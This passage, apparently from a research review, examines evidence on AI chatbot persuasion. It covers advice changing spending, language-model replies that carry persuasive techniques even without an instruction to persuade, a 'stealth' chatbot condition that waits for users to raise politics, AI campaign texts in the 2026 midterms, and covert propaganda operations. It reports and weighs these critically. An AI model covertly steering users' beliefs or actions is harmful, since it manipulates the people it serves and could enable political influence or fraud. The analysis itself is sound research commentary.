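Advice can also change what people do without changing what they believe. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans and let a random selection of them discuss inflation and their finances with an AI assistant for up to five minutes. People mostly asked about household budgets, and the assistant generally recommended spending less. The advice changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but it hardly changed their uncertainty about inflation or their understanding of economics. Asking people only about their beliefs before and after the conversation would have missed most of this influence.

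Both experiments removed the instruction to persuade, but they still assigned people to a conversation on a chosen subject. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) used more everyday topics but no real users. They turned 40 Reddit posts about marketing, politics, mental health and general curiosity into opening questions, and simulated 6,000 conversations with five models. A language model then labelled persuasive techniques in the replies.

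Of 7,657 language model replies written without any instruction to persuade, 7,654 contained at least one persuasion technique and 69% contained a logical appeal. Of 372 popular human comments on the same posts, 63% contained a technique and 23% a logical appeal.

A measure that counts 99.96% of replies as persuasive can't distinguish persuasion from ordinary help. The list of 40 techniques includes encouragement and evidence, so a chatbot that gives reasons for its advice will usually count as persuasive. Longer replies also have more room for a technique. The mix of techniques is more informative than the total. When Poungpeth and colleagues told the models to persuade, "reflective thinking", which encourages users to think for themselves, fell from about 21% of replies to 4%. They note that using a technique doesn't make a message persuasive, and they didn't measure users' attitudes.

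### The dispute over real-world influence

Some commentators argue that the large effects found in experiments have not carried over to everyday life. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts the experimental results but considers attention the main obstacle. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further, arguing that persuasion in studies does not translate into persuasion outside them.

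The most direct evidence in Tadepalli's post concerns text messages in the 2026 American midterm elections. In one campaign, 1.7% of the voters texted by an AI replied, and 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. That would be 170 to 340 long exchanges for every 100,000 voters texted. CBS News reported in *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* that some campaigns used such texts mainly to hear from voters and only sometimes to persuade them, so the reply rate is better evidence about reach than about persuasion.

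Tadepalli also points to the election results. Republicans accounted for about 90% of spending on AI-generated advertisements, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Tadepalli argues that if the advertisements had worked, Republicans should have beaten their polls. But the advertisements might have helped Republicans slightly while something else helped Democrats more, and nobody knows how the races would have gone without them. The advertisements were also not conversations, which produce the largest effects in experiments.

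The lack of a visible swing in the results does not rule out a large effect on the few people who replied to the text messages. If all of the 1.7% who replied had moved as much as people did after Kalla's open conversation, support would have risen by only 0.017 × 21, or about 0.4 percentage points, which is a tenth of the polling error.

The post's evidence on foreign propaganda has similar limits. In OpenAI's first report on covert campaigns that used its models, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they had spread. The low scores show that those operations failed to find an audience, but not how real readers would have responded. The report also dates from 2024, before the models in the strongest persuasion experiments existed.

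The opposing argument is that anyone who can get people's attention could produce effects like those in the experiments. Chen, Kalla and colleagues judged in 2025 that chatbots posed no substantially greater threat than existing campaign methods, but warned that this could change as models improved and getting people to talk to them became easier. Kalla's open conversation supports the opposing argument by showing a large effect among people who had been using a chatbot for weeks. The petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues extend the argument to an immediate action, though again among people in a paid study.

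This evidence shows what happens once someone starts talking to a chatbot, but not how many people an organisation could get to start. Kalla's stealth group covers one approach, waiting for users to bring up politics. It doesn't cover having the chatbot bring up politics itself, or paying people to listen. Users might abandon a chatbot that kept returning to politics, so a test of that approach would have to record who stopped using it as well as whose opinions changed.

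Whether a small average effect matters also depends on the number of users and the kind of harm. If the 1-point stealth effect were real and held for 10 million users, about 100,000 more people would favour the policy, which could decide a close vote. The average is the wrong measure for fraud, one of the dangers Simon lists. A swindler who persuades only 100 of the million people he reaches barely changes average behaviour, but he may take the savings of everyone he persuades.
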